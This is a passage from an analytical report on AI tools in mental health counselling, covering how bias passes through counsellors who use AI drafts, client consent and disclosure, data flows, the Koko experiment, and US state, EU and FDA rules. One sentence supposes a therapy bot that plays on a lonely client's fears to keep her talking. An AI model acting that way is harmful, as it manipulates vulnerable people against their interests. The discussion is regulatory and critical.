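Pham and colleagues also propose a larger change, in which clients who are willing to talk to a bot do so, with a human available if needed, and everyone else gets a counsellor. Counsellors would then have fewer clients, and their tools could be designed to support skill and attention instead of speed. But a client's willingness to use a bot reveals little about how much danger she is in. The service would first have to show that its bot recognises a crisis and that a human responds in time.

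### Bias that passes through a person

Researchers can test whether a bot treats one group of clients worse than another by sending it matched messages and comparing the replies. But when a counsellor uses an AI tool, the client receives the counsellor's message, and each message may look like a reasonable professional choice. In their ethical analysis, Steigerwald and colleagues warn that counsellors may pass on a model's bias while believing they are exercising independent judgement.

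An invented example shows how a counsellor can reduce a bias without removing it. Suppose every client in two equally large groups needs a direct question about suicide. The model's drafts include it for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, perhaps because people in group B describe distress less directly. Counsellors notice half of the omissions and add the question. If p is the share of drafts that include the question and c is the share of omissions that counsellors correct, then:

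share of clients asked = p + c(1 − p)

For group A, this is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. For group B, it is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. The counsellors have halved the gap from 20 percentage points to 10. A counsellor who saw 20 such clients from each group would fail to ask roughly four clients in group A and six in group B, and no one could detect a bias from those numbers. Across 2,000 clients in each group, the figures would be about 400 and 600.

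If counsellors asked 75% of both groups before the tool arrived, the tool has made the service better for group A and worse for group B. The overall rate is still 75%, so a manager who looks only at the average will conclude that nothing has changed. Steigerwald and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring both the model's performance and changes in counsellors' behaviour towards different groups.

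To do this, a service has to keep each draft alongside the message the counsellor sent. It should also record the software version, how long the draft was on screen and how many chats were open. Reviewers should then read a random sample that includes unedited drafts. The Indian study analysed only substantial edits, which is the right way to learn what counsellors change, but a bias that nobody noticed would be in the drafts they sent unedited.

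Evaluations also need to compare assisted with unassisted work. Counsellors choose when to ask for a draft, often because a conversation is difficult, so chats with and without drafts will differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. A service could solve this by turning the tool off on randomly chosen shifts and comparing how counsellors treated each group of clients with and without it. It could also use the shifts without the tool to check whether counsellors' unaided skills were declining. Clients on those shifts would not be missing a proven benefit, because nobody has shown that these tools improve clients' outcomes.

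Reviewers also need to know which group a client belongs to, but crisis lines often don't ask. The client's age was available for about a third of the 75,777 conversations at the Indian helpline that Shah and colleagues studied, and gender for about a quarter. Collecting more personal details could deter people who value anonymity. A voluntary question after the chat would be less intrusive, though the people who answer it may not be typical of all clients.

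### Who is responsible for an approved message

It is fair to hold the counsellor responsible for what she sends if she had the time and information to reject the draft. If the service gave her four chats when she could safely check drafts in only three, it should share responsibility for an error she missed. So should a developer who knew of a fault and didn't disclose it. The logs that reveal bias would also help establish which of these happened. Steigerwald and colleagues want clear rules for documenting, reviewing and overriding AI suggestions.

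Logs can also reduce a counsellor's professional autonomy. If managers rank counsellors by how many drafts they edit, some will change a few words just to improve their ranking. It would be better to use the figures to assess the tool and the caseload, and to review individual conversations in supervision, where a counsellor can explain why she accepted a draft.

Autonomy also requires a real option not to use the tool. CAIA's closed panels and the Indian helpline's voluntary copilot both formally provide one. But if a service sets everyone's caseload by the speed of colleagues who use drafts, a counsellor who prefers to write her own replies will fall behind, and she will lose that option once someone compares their output.

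## Consent and disclosure when the client cannot see the AI

A client who writes to a human counsellor may not know that the counsellor is using an AI tool, because the chat window looks the same whether or not a model is processing the messages. The counsellor knows about the tool, so she can decline to use it. Trainees and users of openly labelled bots also know that they are using AI.

People seem to assume they are dealing with a human unless told otherwise. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, showed invented exchanges between patients and clinicians to 1,455 members of a patient panel at an American health system. Some replies came with a statement that the clinician had written them, some with a statement that AI had, and some with neither. Readers were about as satisfied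 when told nothing as when told that a human had written the reply.

A client on a chat line cannot see whether the counsellor is using an AI tool, though a client in a consulting room may notice one. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas whose therapist mentioned trying an AI note-taker. Quinn asked to research it first. Halfway through the session, she noticed that her therapist had stopped taking notes and propped up an iPad, and realised it was recording her. The therapist later offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her and found someone else.

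### Where the client's words go

Suppose a client writes to a chat line that her husband has threatened her, and the counsellor asks an AI tool to draft a reply. Her message may pass through six places.

| Place | What is there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| The client's phone | The whole chat | The client, and anyone who can unlock the phone |
| The connection to the service | Encrypted text | Nobody, though the messaging company may see when and how often she writes |
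| The service's system | Readable text | The counsellor, supervisors and technical staff with access |
| The model | Her message and usually much of the earlier chat | Potentially staff at the company that runs the model |
| The model company's logs | A copy of the request and the draft, unless the contract forbids it | Company staff with access, or a hacker |
| The service's records | The chat, with any summaries, flags and drafts | Colleagues, auditors, researchers and sometimes a court |

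End-to-end encryption protects the message only on its way to the service, because the service is one of the two ends. Even if the message is encrypted again on its way to the model, the model needs readable text to process it. A service that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send messages to an outside company, though its own staff could still read them and its records could still contain them.

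A company that promises to delete the audio of a session may still keep a transcript of everything the client said. The co-chief executive of Berries, which sells an AI note-taker to therapists, told NPR that it deletes the audio immediately and does not train its models on the content. But it stores the transcripts, on servers that comply with the US health privacy law HIPAA, so deleting the audio protects little more than the client's voice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, points out in the same NPR report that systems that fully comply with HIPAA still suffer major data breaches.

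A model may also read a conversation long after it has ended. Shah and colleagues had an OpenAI model examine tens of thousands of chats from the Indian crisis line to study clients who suspected that their counsellor was an AI. They took the sensible precautions of using a service that retains no data, under a contract to protect health information, and an ethics review board decided that the project did not count as research on human subjects. Human counsellors had conducted all these chats without AI, and one client had written, "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai". A client who is promised that a human will write the replies still does not know whether software will read the conversation later.

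A counsellor can also bypass a service's safeguards by pasting a client's message into their own chatbot account. The Indian helpline forbids unapproved AI during chats, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out its use. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians never to put identifiable information into a public model unless their institution has approved it and secured the data.

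### What clients suspect

Clients at the Indian helpline voiced suspicion of AI in 0.8% of these chats in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. The helpline introduced the copilot only that month, and the study excluded chats involving it, so the rise probably reflects growing familiarity with AI. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the helpline's chats.

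Of the suspicious clients, 21.5% said they preferred a human. This probably understates the preference, because only 262 of the 1,157 revealed any attitude to AI. Of those 262, 250 wanted a human, ten were ambivalent and two wanted an AI. People who contact a human helpline have presumably already decided against a chatbot, so these figures don't describe everyone in distress.

Clients were poor at telling a person from a machine. Their suspicion seemed to come mostly from unanswered questions and repetitive or impersonal replies, but in some cases it came from slow replies, which are not typical of software. Some counsellors interviewed by Pham and colleagues believed the opposite, that instant replies and perfect grammar revealed the copilot. A service therefore can't rely on clients to notice a hidden tool and bring it up.

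Suicidal thoughts or intentions came up in 28% of the suspicious chats, compared with 16% of all chats. This may be because long conversations leave more time for both suicide and suspicion to come up. Still, many of the people asking whether anyone is there may be in danger.

When clients asked, 84% of counsellors reassured them, usually by saying that they were human. About 18% of the reassured clients kept pressing, became frustrated, left or reacted in some other way that left the matter unsettled. When the counsellor changed the subject instead, 52% kept pressing, became frustrated or left. Counsellors chose how to respond and may have avoided the question more often with clients who were already angry, so the gap may exaggerate the benefit of a direct answer.

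One counsellor wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!", and the reassurance worked partly because it was true. A counsellor who has just sent a draft written by a model can't honestly write that.

### What an AI label does

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared people's reactions to replies from humans and from AI, and varied which source the recipients believed each reply came from. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that the two kinds of reply did equally well when they were labelled accurately, so the label cancelled out the AI's advantage.

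A counsellor's tool raises a slightly different question, because a human and a machine share the work. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and told each person that it came from a doctor, AI or both. In the first experiment, readers found the joint advice less empathetic (d = 0.26) and less reliable (d = 0.29) than the doctor's, and rated it no better than advice from AI alone. In the second, readers were also less willing to follow the joint advice than the doctor's.

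The effects are small, and the second experiment described the joint advice as written by a chatbot and revised by a doctor. That fits a counsellor who edits complete drafts, but not one who writes her own message and accepts a suggested phrase. Participants also judged advice given to someone else, by a doctor they had never met.

Cavalier's experiment suggests that a service could disclose its use of AI with little loss of satisfaction. On a five-point scale, readers were 0.30 points more satisfied with AI drafts than with clinicians' own messages, perhaps because the drafts were longer and more detailed. Disclosing AI lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with saying nothing. The researchers found no sign that this reduction depended on whether AI or a clinician had written the message, and it was no larger for a possible cancer than for a repeat prescription. If the two effects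 add up, a disclosed AI draft would still score about 0.21 points higher than an unlabelled human message. But none of the messages was about despair, and clients in despair may care much more about who is writing.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which people read replies that were all written by AI, some of them under a human's name. The more they believed that AI had edited a supposedly human reply, the less empathetic they found it. A service that keeps its AI tool secret may therefore still lose some of the perceived empathy it would lose by disclosing the tool. Clients who suspect AI may also find replies less empathetic when the service's counsellors wrote every word themselves.

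### What happened at Koko

The best-known case of supposedly secret AI in mental health support is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Koko is a free service where users send each other encouraging messages. In October 2022, it let users ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for a draft they could send, edit or reject. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test produced 30,000 messages for about 4,000 people. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages above purely human ones, and response times halved.

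Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, then wrote on Twitter that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris replied that "people" meant himself and his team, who found the messages sterile. He also said that each assisted message carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated its report, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to include his account, along with criticism that Koko had not put the experiment before an ethics board.

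If Morris is right, Koko disclosed the AI but did not obtain meaningful consent. A recipient who learns of the AI from a note on a finished message can no longer prevent its use. She also can't tell from "in collaboration" whether another user wrote the message and the bot tidied it, or the bot wrote it and the user sent it.

### Should counsellors have to say?

Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) describes surveys cited by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use in their care. The usual American legal test for disclosure is whether the information would matter to a reasonable patient's decision, and for many patients it evidently would.

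One argument against disclosure is that clinicians already use many aids without mentioning them. Doctors don't usually tell patients that software has read their electrocardiogram. A participant in the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether a surgeon must also get permission for each type of suture. Some patients agree. One in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me", though another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Steigerwald and colleagues worry that discussing background software too much could disturb the counselling relationship.

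The suture is a poor analogy for an AI draft, because producing the draft can pass a client's secrets to another company, and the client may think the counsellor wrote it. In counselling, the words are most of the treatment, and part of their value to the client is that somebody read her message and chose them for her. One Indian counsellor said of the copilot's drafts, "They're still not my sentences". A client could reasonably care who wrote the sentences, even if they are good.

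Whether secrecy protects the relationship depends on how often clients find out. Suppose that disclosure lowers each client's trust by some amount, and that a client who finds out for herself loses ten times as much. Secrecy then does more damage overall if more than one client in ten finds out. Nobody has measured either loss in real counselling. The experiments tested single messages between strangers, while Quinn had trusted her therapist for two years. Even if secrecy preserved more trust, it would do so by hiding a fact that many clients would have acted on.

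### Different tasks, different duties

The need for disclosure can vary with the task. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that using AI to correct a clinician's grammar may not need individual disclosure, but using it to estimate a particular patient's risk does. It recommends asking, among other things, whether the output reaches the patient, whether the software uses identifiable data and whether a reasonable patient would care.

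According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues propose a shorter test, in which disclosure depends on the risk of physical harm and on how far the patient can act on the information. This works well for a tool that flags suicide risk, but less well for one that drafts sympathetic messages. Such messages are unlikely to cause physical harm, yet they are probably what clients would most object to receiving from a machine. A test for counselling should therefore also consider whether AI wrote the counsellor's words.

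The features of a task that matter most for a counselling client are how much of her conversation the software reads and whether its wording reaches her. Appointment software that sees only a name and a time needs no more than a line in the privacy notice. If the same software reads messages to work out who needs an urgent appointment, it is assessing risk, and the client should know.

A summary is no better for privacy than a draft, even though it never reaches the client, because the model has to read everything to write it. Clients should learn about summaries before they start to confide, and be able to refuse them. Empathetic replies drafted by the model raise the same privacy concern and also reach the client, so the counsellor should get the client's agreement before using them.

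Under a stricter rule in *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians*, clinicians must disclose any use of AI in a client's treatment, including how the tool affects the treatment, how it handles data and which other companies are involved. This rule is simpler to follow and leaves less room for excuses, but a client who has read about the appointment software, the spelling checker and the translation tool may not notice the sentence about AI drafting replies. A service could publish the full list of its AI tools on its website and have counsellors mention only those that read the conversation or help to write it.

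### Can brief processing stand in for consent?

Steigerwald and colleagues argue that when a client has not explicitly consented to AI, it becomes essential to process her words only briefly and keep as little as possible. This is good security advice, because nobody can steal or subpoena a deleted copy. But it does not answer a client who objects to a machine reading her messages at all, however briefly it keeps them.

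Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any operation on personal data counts as processing, even if it lasts only a second. Information about a person's mental health belongs to a special category that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers health or social care if the people responsible for the data have a legal duty of secrecy. A professional counselling service may be able to rely on the care exception and use an AI tool without asking for consent. A peer-support app whose volunteers have no such duty would find it much harder to rely on that exception.

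Whichever exception a counselling service uses, it must still tell clients why it processes their data, who receives the data and how long it will keep the data. European law may therefore allow the service to use AI without a client's consent, but it rarely allows this without the client's knowledge. Deleting data quickly helps the service meet its separate duty to keep data no longer than necessary, but does not replace an exception or a notice.

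HIPAA is more permissive. The American providers it covers can share a patient's information for treatment without asking the patient, and can pass it to a software company that has signed a contract to protect it. A free helpline that never bills an insurer generally falls outside HIPAA. State law can be stricter. Illinois, for example, requires written consent when AI helps with recorded or transcribed therapy sessions.

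Deleting everything would destroy the AI's drafts, which a service needs to check its tool for bias and a client may need as evidence if she complains about a reply. The service can keep the drafts with less risk to privacy by forbidding the model company to keep anything, storing them itself for a fixed period, and letting only reviewers open them. It then has to tell clients about those records, and if it advertises that the AI keeps nothing, it has to add that the service keeps the drafts.

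### Consent that a client can use

A long form that clients must sign before getting help is a poor way to obtain consent. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* calls this "front-door consent", because the patient's only choices are to accept everything or go without care. Owens told NPR that people scroll through such forms or feel pressured to agree, and recommended discussing any recording aloud.

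Steigerwald and colleagues want clients to be able to give permissions separately and withdraw them later. For a counselling service, that might mean one choice about summaries, another about drafts and a third about research or training models. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* recommends putting AI into a treatment agreement that client and clinician can both revisit. This suits a client who comes back every week and may realise only in the third session that she minds the use of AI. The counsellor should explain that a tool can be turned off for the next message, but text that a model has already processed can't be recalled.

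Temsah and colleagues agree with Steigerwald's group that clients should not be penalised for choosing a human-only service, but deny that an institution must always run a complete parallel service without AI for those who refuse it. They distinguish a request to leave AI out from a request for extra staff and systems. Turning off AI drafts is mostly the first kind, since the counsellor can still write the messages. Opting out of software that sorts the waiting list is closer to the second, because someone has to read the messages the software would have processed.

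Clients who refuse AI drafts can still face a hidden penalty if the service has set its caseloads on the assumption that everyone accepts them. Suppose a counsellor takes 60 seconds to handle a message without a draft and 40 seconds with one. If one client in five refuses, the average is 44 seconds, so the service needs 10% more counsellor time than if everyone had agreed. It can make all clients wait slightly longer or pay for more staff. If it puts the people who refused in a slower queue, many will agree to AI because they need help sooner.

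### Asking someone in a crisis

Someone who is thinking about suicide is in no condition to compare data policies, and should not have to answer a question about software before a counsellor will talk to them. But distress doesn't remove their right to decide. The GDPR has an exception for protecting life, which applies to health data only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it usually doesn't cover someone who is frightened but able to type.

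The service can give the essential facts in its opening message, where the Indian helpline already puts its policies. Two or three sentences are enough: "A trained counsellor will read and answer your messages. Software also checks them for signs of danger. You can ask us about this at any time." Risk flags are useful only if they work from the first message, so a European service would have to rely on the care exception for them rather than consent.

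The counsellor can write the first few messages without AI drafts, so that the client gets human help at once and isn't interrupted by a request for permission. Once the conversation is calmer, the counsellor can say that software sometimes suggests wording to her and ask whether the client minds. If the client ignores the question, the drafting tool stays off.

Counsellors also need a truthful answer for clients who ask whether they are talking to an AI. Of the five disclosures in Cavalier's survey, patients most often chose the one saying that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools" (33% of first choices). That wording could describe a spelling checker, and patients may have liked it because it revealed so little. A counsellor could say instead, "I'm a person, and I'm reading what you write. A program sometimes suggests wording, and I decide what to send.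 I can turn it off." This is honest only if the counsellor does read and decide. No one has tested whether it would reassure clients as well as a plain denial did, but a helpline could find out by comparing a few answers of this kind.

The request to use the conversation for research or to train a model should come later still, some days after the conversation and from someone other than the counsellor. A client whose counsellor has just helped her through a suicidal crisis may agree out of gratitude.

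## What laws and professional codes allow for each use

Privacy law governs what a counselling service may do with a client's words. Several American states now regulate which parts of counselling an AI may do. The clearest of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025. It distinguishes a bot that treats people from a tool that helps a professional, much as Steigerwald and colleagues do, but its wording creates problems for some tools that fall between the two.

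### What Illinois permits and forbids

The Act divides the work around therapy into three kinds of task. Administrative support means scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data for trends, and finding outside services for a client. Therapeutic communication is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural problems. It covers reflecting a client's feelings, offering reassurance or empathy, and giving advice about treatment.

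A licensed professional may use AI for administrative and supplementary support if she keeps full responsibility for what it does. She may not let it:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Nobody else may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, with or without AI, because a licensed professional has to conduct it.

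If a session is recorded or transcribed, the professional also needs the client's consent before using AI for supplementary support. She must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must agree in writing and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI does not count, so the "front-door consent" that medical ethicists have criticised would often be invalid in Illinois.

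The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each. The amount depends on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company's bot treated 1,000 people in Illinois, the regulator might count the product as one violation or each person's treatment as a separate one, so the maximum penalty could be $10,000 or $10 million.

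### Applying the Act to bots

Illinois law bans companies from selling therapy bots to people in the state, however well the bots perform. Hiring a licensed professional to supervise the bot would not make it legal, because licensed professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. A clinic there could not offer Therabot as the Dartmouth trial did, with staff reading the bot's replies after it had sent them. The ban also covers bots that counsellors assign for use between sessions. It may cover a bot that only collects a sleep diary, since the diary is part of treating insomnia.

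The legal status of wellness apps is less clear. The Act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. In IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), state representative Bob Morgan promised that residents would keep their relaxation and calming apps. A recorded breathing exercise clearly fits the exemption. A chatbot that asks a user why she can't sleep, then helps her question the thoughts that keep her awake, may not fit, even if its maker calls it a wellness product. The Act's definition of therapy includes services provided to "improve" someone's mental health, which is the purpose of most wellness apps.

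The Act is even harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because it contains no test for a product whose users decide its purpose. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy, but ChatGPT will conduct something close to a therapy session for anyone who asks.

### Applying it to counsellors' tools

An AI note-taker is the easiest case, because the Act lists therapy notes as supplementary support. A therapist working in person needs written consent before giving a recording to the software. It is unclear whether this rule applies to text-based counselling, where the chat is already a transcript. A service could argue that it has recorded nothing beyond the conversation itself, but a client could answer that the rule exists to protect anyone whose exact words a machine can read, including every client on a chat line. Asking for consent would be much easier for the service than resolving that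 dispute.

Two parts of the Act support different answers on whether a counsellor may use AI to draft replies to clients. She may let AI generate therapeutic recommendations if she reviews and approves them, and a draft that she reads and sends herself is not a direct interaction between the AI and the client. But she may use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and neither may involve therapeutic communication. The only messages the Act expressly lets AI draft are about logistics and contain no therapeutic advice.

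On a strict reading, then, a model may propose a treatment plan for the counsellor to approve but may not draft "That sounds exhausting" for her to send. This makes more sense if lawmakers wanted the words of therapy to come from a person than if they wanted to prevent harm, since a bad plan can do more damage than a clumsy sentence. CAIA, which suggests methods and hypotheses but never writes the reply, would be easier to defend in Illinois than the Indian crisis line's copilot.

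The ban on detecting emotions or mental states has no exception for human review. Suicidal intent is surely a mental state, so a licensed counsellor who uses software to flag signs of it appears to break the law, even if she reads every message herself and treats the flag only as a reminder to ask about suicide. Such a flag is among the more defensible uses of AI in counselling, provided that it doesn't make her less vigilant. A lawyer might argue that the software only detects words associated with suicide and leaves the counsellor to judge the client's mental state. That argument works better for a keyword search than for a language model asked to judge whether someone is at risk.

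The same clause might affect summaries. If a client writes that she feels hopeless, software can repeat this in a summary without detecting an emotion. But if it adds that she seems angry with her mother, it has inferred one. Counsellors in Illinois would be safer with software that reports what clients wrote and leaves the interpretation to the counsellor.

### Peer supporters, trainees and physicians

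The Act does not apply to peer support, which it defines as encouragement and guidance from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, without clinical intervention. A peer supporter could use HAILEY to make a message more empathetic, while a licensed counsellor who did the same might face a penalty. Lawmakers had a reason to exempt informal help, but the exemption gives people with less training more freedom to use AI than licensed counsellors have.

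The exemption doesn't clearly cover every volunteer crisis line either, because a volunteer without lived experience is not a peer supporter under the definition. If a crisis conversation counts as a service to improve mental health, the Act seems to require a licensed professional to conduct it, whether or not anyone uses AI. A bot with an invented history of depression could not use the exemption, because it is not a person with lived experience.

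Simulated clients appear to fall outside the Act because nobody is receiving therapy. A model can therefore generate the client's emotions, and a second model can grade how well the trainee recognises them. If the college applied the grading software to her sessions with real clients, it would be analysing therapeutic conversations, and the client's consent and the limits on detecting emotions would become relevant.

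The Act's definition of a licensed professional ends with a general category that expressly excludes physicians, so its limits on AI may not apply to psychiatrists. But the Act also allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. Read literally, that rule would then bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

### Other American states

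Published lists of states that ban AI therapy differ. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. The survey includes Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) includes Utah, Colorado and Maine but omits Rhode Island and Vermont.

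Part of the disagreement comes from the word "ban". Utah permits and regulates mental health chatbots, so its law counts as an AI therapy law but not as a ban. Tennessee restricts only how companies present their products. Moen also included only laws he could read in an official source. His descriptions of five of them show how they differ.

| State | In force from | Main rules | Penalty per violation |
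|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI; its operator may not sell users' health information or target advertisements using what they type | Up to $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care; schools may not use it as a counsellor | Up to $15,000 |
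| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and they may use AI only for support tasks | Up to $10,000 |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Much the same structure as Illinois, with written consent for AI in recorded sessions | No set amount |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Companies may not advertise or represent AI as able to act as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

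Vermont passed its own version of the Illinois model in June 2026, according to Moen.

Utah's law focuses most on what happens during a conversation. The chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first use, again when a user returns after seven days, and whenever someone asks. A company that files a safety policy with the state can use it as a legal defence. These rules protect clients from being deceived into thinking the chatbot is human and from having what they tell it sold, but they do not require anyone to show that the chatbot helps them.

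Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" has a different weakness, which is that it most restricts developers who build clinical safeguards and say what their product is for. It plainly covers a company that gives a model a course of CBT, a crisis classifier and a team of clinicians, but it doesn't cover a company that sells a general chatbot, although many of its users will ask it for the same help.

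Many states have also regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional conversation. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found such laws in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and due to take effect in nine more states in 2027. The laws differ in which products they cover, but they commonly deal with disclosure, protection of minors, crisis procedures, and false claims to provide licensed services. Their advantage over a therapy ban is that a company cannot avoid them just by leaving the word "therapy" out of its advertising.

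### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California nearly adopted a revised version of the Illinois Act. Senate Bill 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The bill would have dealt with several of the problems in Illinois.

Its most important change was to human review. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), applied the limits on detecting emotions, making therapeutic decisions and communicating with clients to AI that acted without a licensed professional's review and approval. A counsellor could have used a distress flag after reviewing it, or a drafted reply after approving it. This matches the difference in risk between a bot and a counsellor's tool much better than the Illinois wording does, because it depends on whether a trained person can stop an error before it reaches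 the client.

The bill also had separate rules for screening. It would have let AI give someone a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional, but not decide without review how urgently that person needed therapy. A clinic could have automated the scoring of a PHQ-9, but if it used software to sort people on a waiting list by risk, a professional would have had to approve the software's decisions. On an overloaded crisis line, that review might take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

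SB 903 would have let AI talk therapeutically to clients without review only if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the tool for that purpose and the tool complied with HIPAA. Developers could therefore have used evidence to get permission for a bot, an option Illinois does not offer.

The California bill was also fairer to employees. An employer that required or authorised an AI tool would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully. A counsellor whose employer made her use the tool would not have faced discipline for a violation caused solely by a feature outside her control. In Illinois, the professional is fully responsible for an AI system's outputs even if somebody else chose the system and set her caseload. The California bill also explicitly covered supervised trainees and allowed spoken consent if the counsellor documented it, which would suit a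 phone or chat service better than a signed form.

California still has narrower rules. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes a ban on AI systems whose advertising or functions imply that a licensed person is providing care or advice. *2025 Legislation Considered by the Board of Behavioral Sciences* dates the underlying law, AB 489, to January 2026. The law stops a bot from posing as a therapist, but does not stop it from offering similar help as a bot.

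Clinics and other health facilities in California must also label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients and explain how to contact a human, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The requirement does not apply if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first, so the law treats human review as a substitute for disclosure. Review is a sensible safeguard against mistakes, but it does not tell clients that AI wrote the message.

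### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by purpose and risk and has no category for counselling, so the three uses come under rules written for other purposes.

Since August 2026, companies that provide chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers counselling bots and, in principle, simulated clients, though a trainee who has logged into a simulator already knows. It does not cover drafting tools in the same way, because the client interacts with the counsellor. The Act's duty to disclose AI-written text applies to text published to inform the public, not to private messages to clients. Data protection law fills part of this gap by requiring a notice.

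Whether the EU's AI Act treats a therapy bot as high-risk depends mostly on medical-device law. It does so if the maker intends the bot to treat depression and European rules require an outside body to assess it as a medical device. If the maker offers the bot only for general well-being, the Act may require little more than disclosure that the bot is AI. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which have applied since February 2025, still cover such a bot. A bot that played on a lonely client's fears to keep her talking could break those bans, but it would be difficult to prove that the bot had caused significant harm.

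Simulators can come under stricter rules. The Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. A model that only plays the client does not evaluate the trainee. One that scores her empathy and selects her next exercise probably falls into this category, and one that decides whether she passes clearly does. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. Keeping a record of a trainee's skills over a whole course looks a lot like profiling.

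If the system were high-risk, a college would have to assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students that it helps to make decisions about them. The developer would have to manage risks, document the system, check its data and design it so that humans can oversee it. If an employer later used the scores to judge a counsellor's performance, the system could also be high-risk under the employment heading. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

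A simulator with no real client can therefore face heavier regulation than a well-being bot that talks to thousands of distressed people. This makes some sense, because a faulty grade can end a trainee's career and trainees cannot easily refuse to be assessed. But the rules treat the simulator as an educational tool, so they protect trainees from unfair marks and do little to check whether trainees are learning to help clients.

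Most tools for counsellors, such as one that summarises a weekly email, are outside the high-risk list, but some used by crisis lines might be on it. The list includes systems that classify emergency calls or triage patients for emergency care. That might cover software that ranks messages to a suicide helpline, particularly if the helpline can send an ambulance.

Europe also treats emotion detection differently from Illinois. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A flag based only on what a client has written is therefore not emotion recognition under the Act. If the software analyses her expression on a video call to infer her emotions, it becomes high-risk, and the service has to tell her about it. So a text-based distress flag that appears unlawful for a licensed counsellor in Illinois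 may face no special AI Act rules in Germany.

### When counselling software is a medical device

Regulators can demand evidence that a bot works mainly through medical-device rules. Whether these rules apply depends on what the maker intends the product to do. In the United States, software meant to treat major depression is generally a medical device, but the FDA usually doesn't review low-risk apps marketed only for relaxation.

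On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA had cleared some products that behave more predictably, such as Rejoyn, a prescription app of structured exercises for adults already taking medication for depression. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription or if it treated children.

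Those variations matter because they leave fewer people who might notice a problem. A doctor who prescribes a bot has at least assessed the patient and may see her again. Someone who downloads it without a prescription has no such protection, and a child may not recognise bad advice. The FDA can also require a maker to monitor the product after release, which may reveal harms that small trials miss.

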